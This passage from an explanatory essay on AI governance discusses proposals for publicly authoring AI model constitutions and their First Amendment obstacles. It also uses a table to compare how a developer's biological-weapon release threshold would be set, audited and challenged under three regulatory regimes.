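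In Abiri's process, the drafters at the narrow point of the hourglass would work largely in private, so that they could bargain and change their minds. The process would be less transparent at that stage than one in which a company published all its drafts. But it would give the public more control, because the drafters could not put their text into effect without the public's approval.

Special AI courts would then hear complaints that a model had broken the constitution. Retraining a model after every judgment would be too expensive, so developers would use the collected judgments as examples when training the next one. Fines or protection from liability would encourage companies to comply, and independent auditors would check the models.

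Abiri calls all this a thought experiment. It assumes that training on a written constitution reliably shapes a model's behaviour, an effect that Huang and colleagues could not measure directly. Big developers might refuse to adapt their models to each country, and small countries might struggle to force them to.

American law presents another obstacle. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of AI constitutions raises First Amendment problems. A court might treat a duty to train on approved principles as compelled speech, as the Supreme Court treated mandatory flag salutes in schools in 1943. Abiri notes that a federal court has also protected a search engine's choice of results as editorial judgement. However, the Supreme Court once upheld rules requiring broadcasters to cover public issues fairly, on the grounds that the rules served the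 audience.

The legal difficulty reflects a good reason for caution, since a government that wrote a chatbot's values could decide how the chatbot described that government to millions of people. This objection is much stronger for rules on political answers than for rules on helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer. The case for public authorship is therefore stronger for safety thresholds than for a whole model-behaviour document.

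In his June article, Frazier tries to avoid compulsion by using the government's buying power. He proposes a council of 100 citizens, chosen at random for two-year terms and given three months of training. They would select three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and petitioners with 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train a model on one of the three. Later councils could amend or replace the constitutions. Citizens would have real power over the text, but a company could avoid the requirement by giving up federal contracts, which would do nothing for the people at risk from its models.

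Frazier reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has doubted whether existing legislatures could handle such a technical task. But in November 2026 Amodei wrote that his essays had constantly stressed the need for AI to be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody had voted for what the companies were building. The two positions are compatible, since Amodei was describing how people should govern AI and Lovely how companies now develop it.

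### One release threshold under three regimes

Suppose a developer's rule is not to release a model that gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. An epidemiologist in Ohio thinks the rule is too loose because she worries less about novices than about trained laboratory technicians, who could do more damage with less help.

| | Published only | Published, with comment and audit | Publicly authored |
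|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Developer | Developer | Public agency, under a statute |
| What happens to her objection | Developer may ignore it | Developer must answer it but may reject it | Agency must answer it, and a court can review the answer |
| Who checks compliance | Attorney general, if something looks wrong | Independent auditor, every year | Government evaluators |
| Who can loosen the rule | Developer, which may tell the public up to 30 days later | Developer, after giving notice | Agency, after notice and comment |
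| Who can stop a release that the rule permits | Nobody, under the disclosure law | Nobody, under the disclosure law | The regulator, if the statute allows it |

If the company only has to publish the rule, she can write an article about technicians and hope that somebody at the company reads it. The attorney general can sue if the company breaks the rule, but a company that fully complied would still release the model she fears.

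A comment period and an audit would help her a lot. The company would have to explain in writing why it had chosen novices, and it might discover that it had no good reason. An auditor could check whether the company's testers interpreted "meaningful help" in the same way for every model. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so outside audits may begin before the Illinois law requires them. But the company might reply that a stricter rule would delay medical research and that the benefits outweigh the danger, and it may be right. She would still have nobody to appeal to, and the company that weighed her safety against the benefits also stood to profit from the release.

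Under a law like the SAFE AI Act, the company could still design its own safeguards, run its own tests and adopt a stricter threshold, but she would take the same objection to a government agency. The agency might reject her argument for the same reason the company did. She could then challenge the decision in court if the agency had ignored her evidence, ask her representative to change the law, or vote against the people responsible. Even if she lost every time, the people deciding would be those whose job was to decide on her behalf.

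A public threshold could easily be worse than the company's, because lobbyists would try to influence the agency and the standard might go out of date. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to show an imminent risk before it acted, so a model that only made a future attack easier might go ahead. Until a better statute took effect, the developer's published rule would be the epidemiologist's only protection, which is a good reason to keep SB 53 in force while Congress debates.

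Government involvement without publication would also serve her badly. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act in effect formalises the Trump administration's existing approach to approving releases. If officials approve models informally, with no statute and no published standard, she cannot read the rule or find out why they applied it as they did. She would know less about their rule than she does about a company's framework under SB 53.

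The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline of a federal bill on 19 November. A discussion draft followed, so people can object to a clause before any member of Congress votes on it. An epidemiologist in Nairobi can read the draft and write to the legislators, but she can't vote them out.
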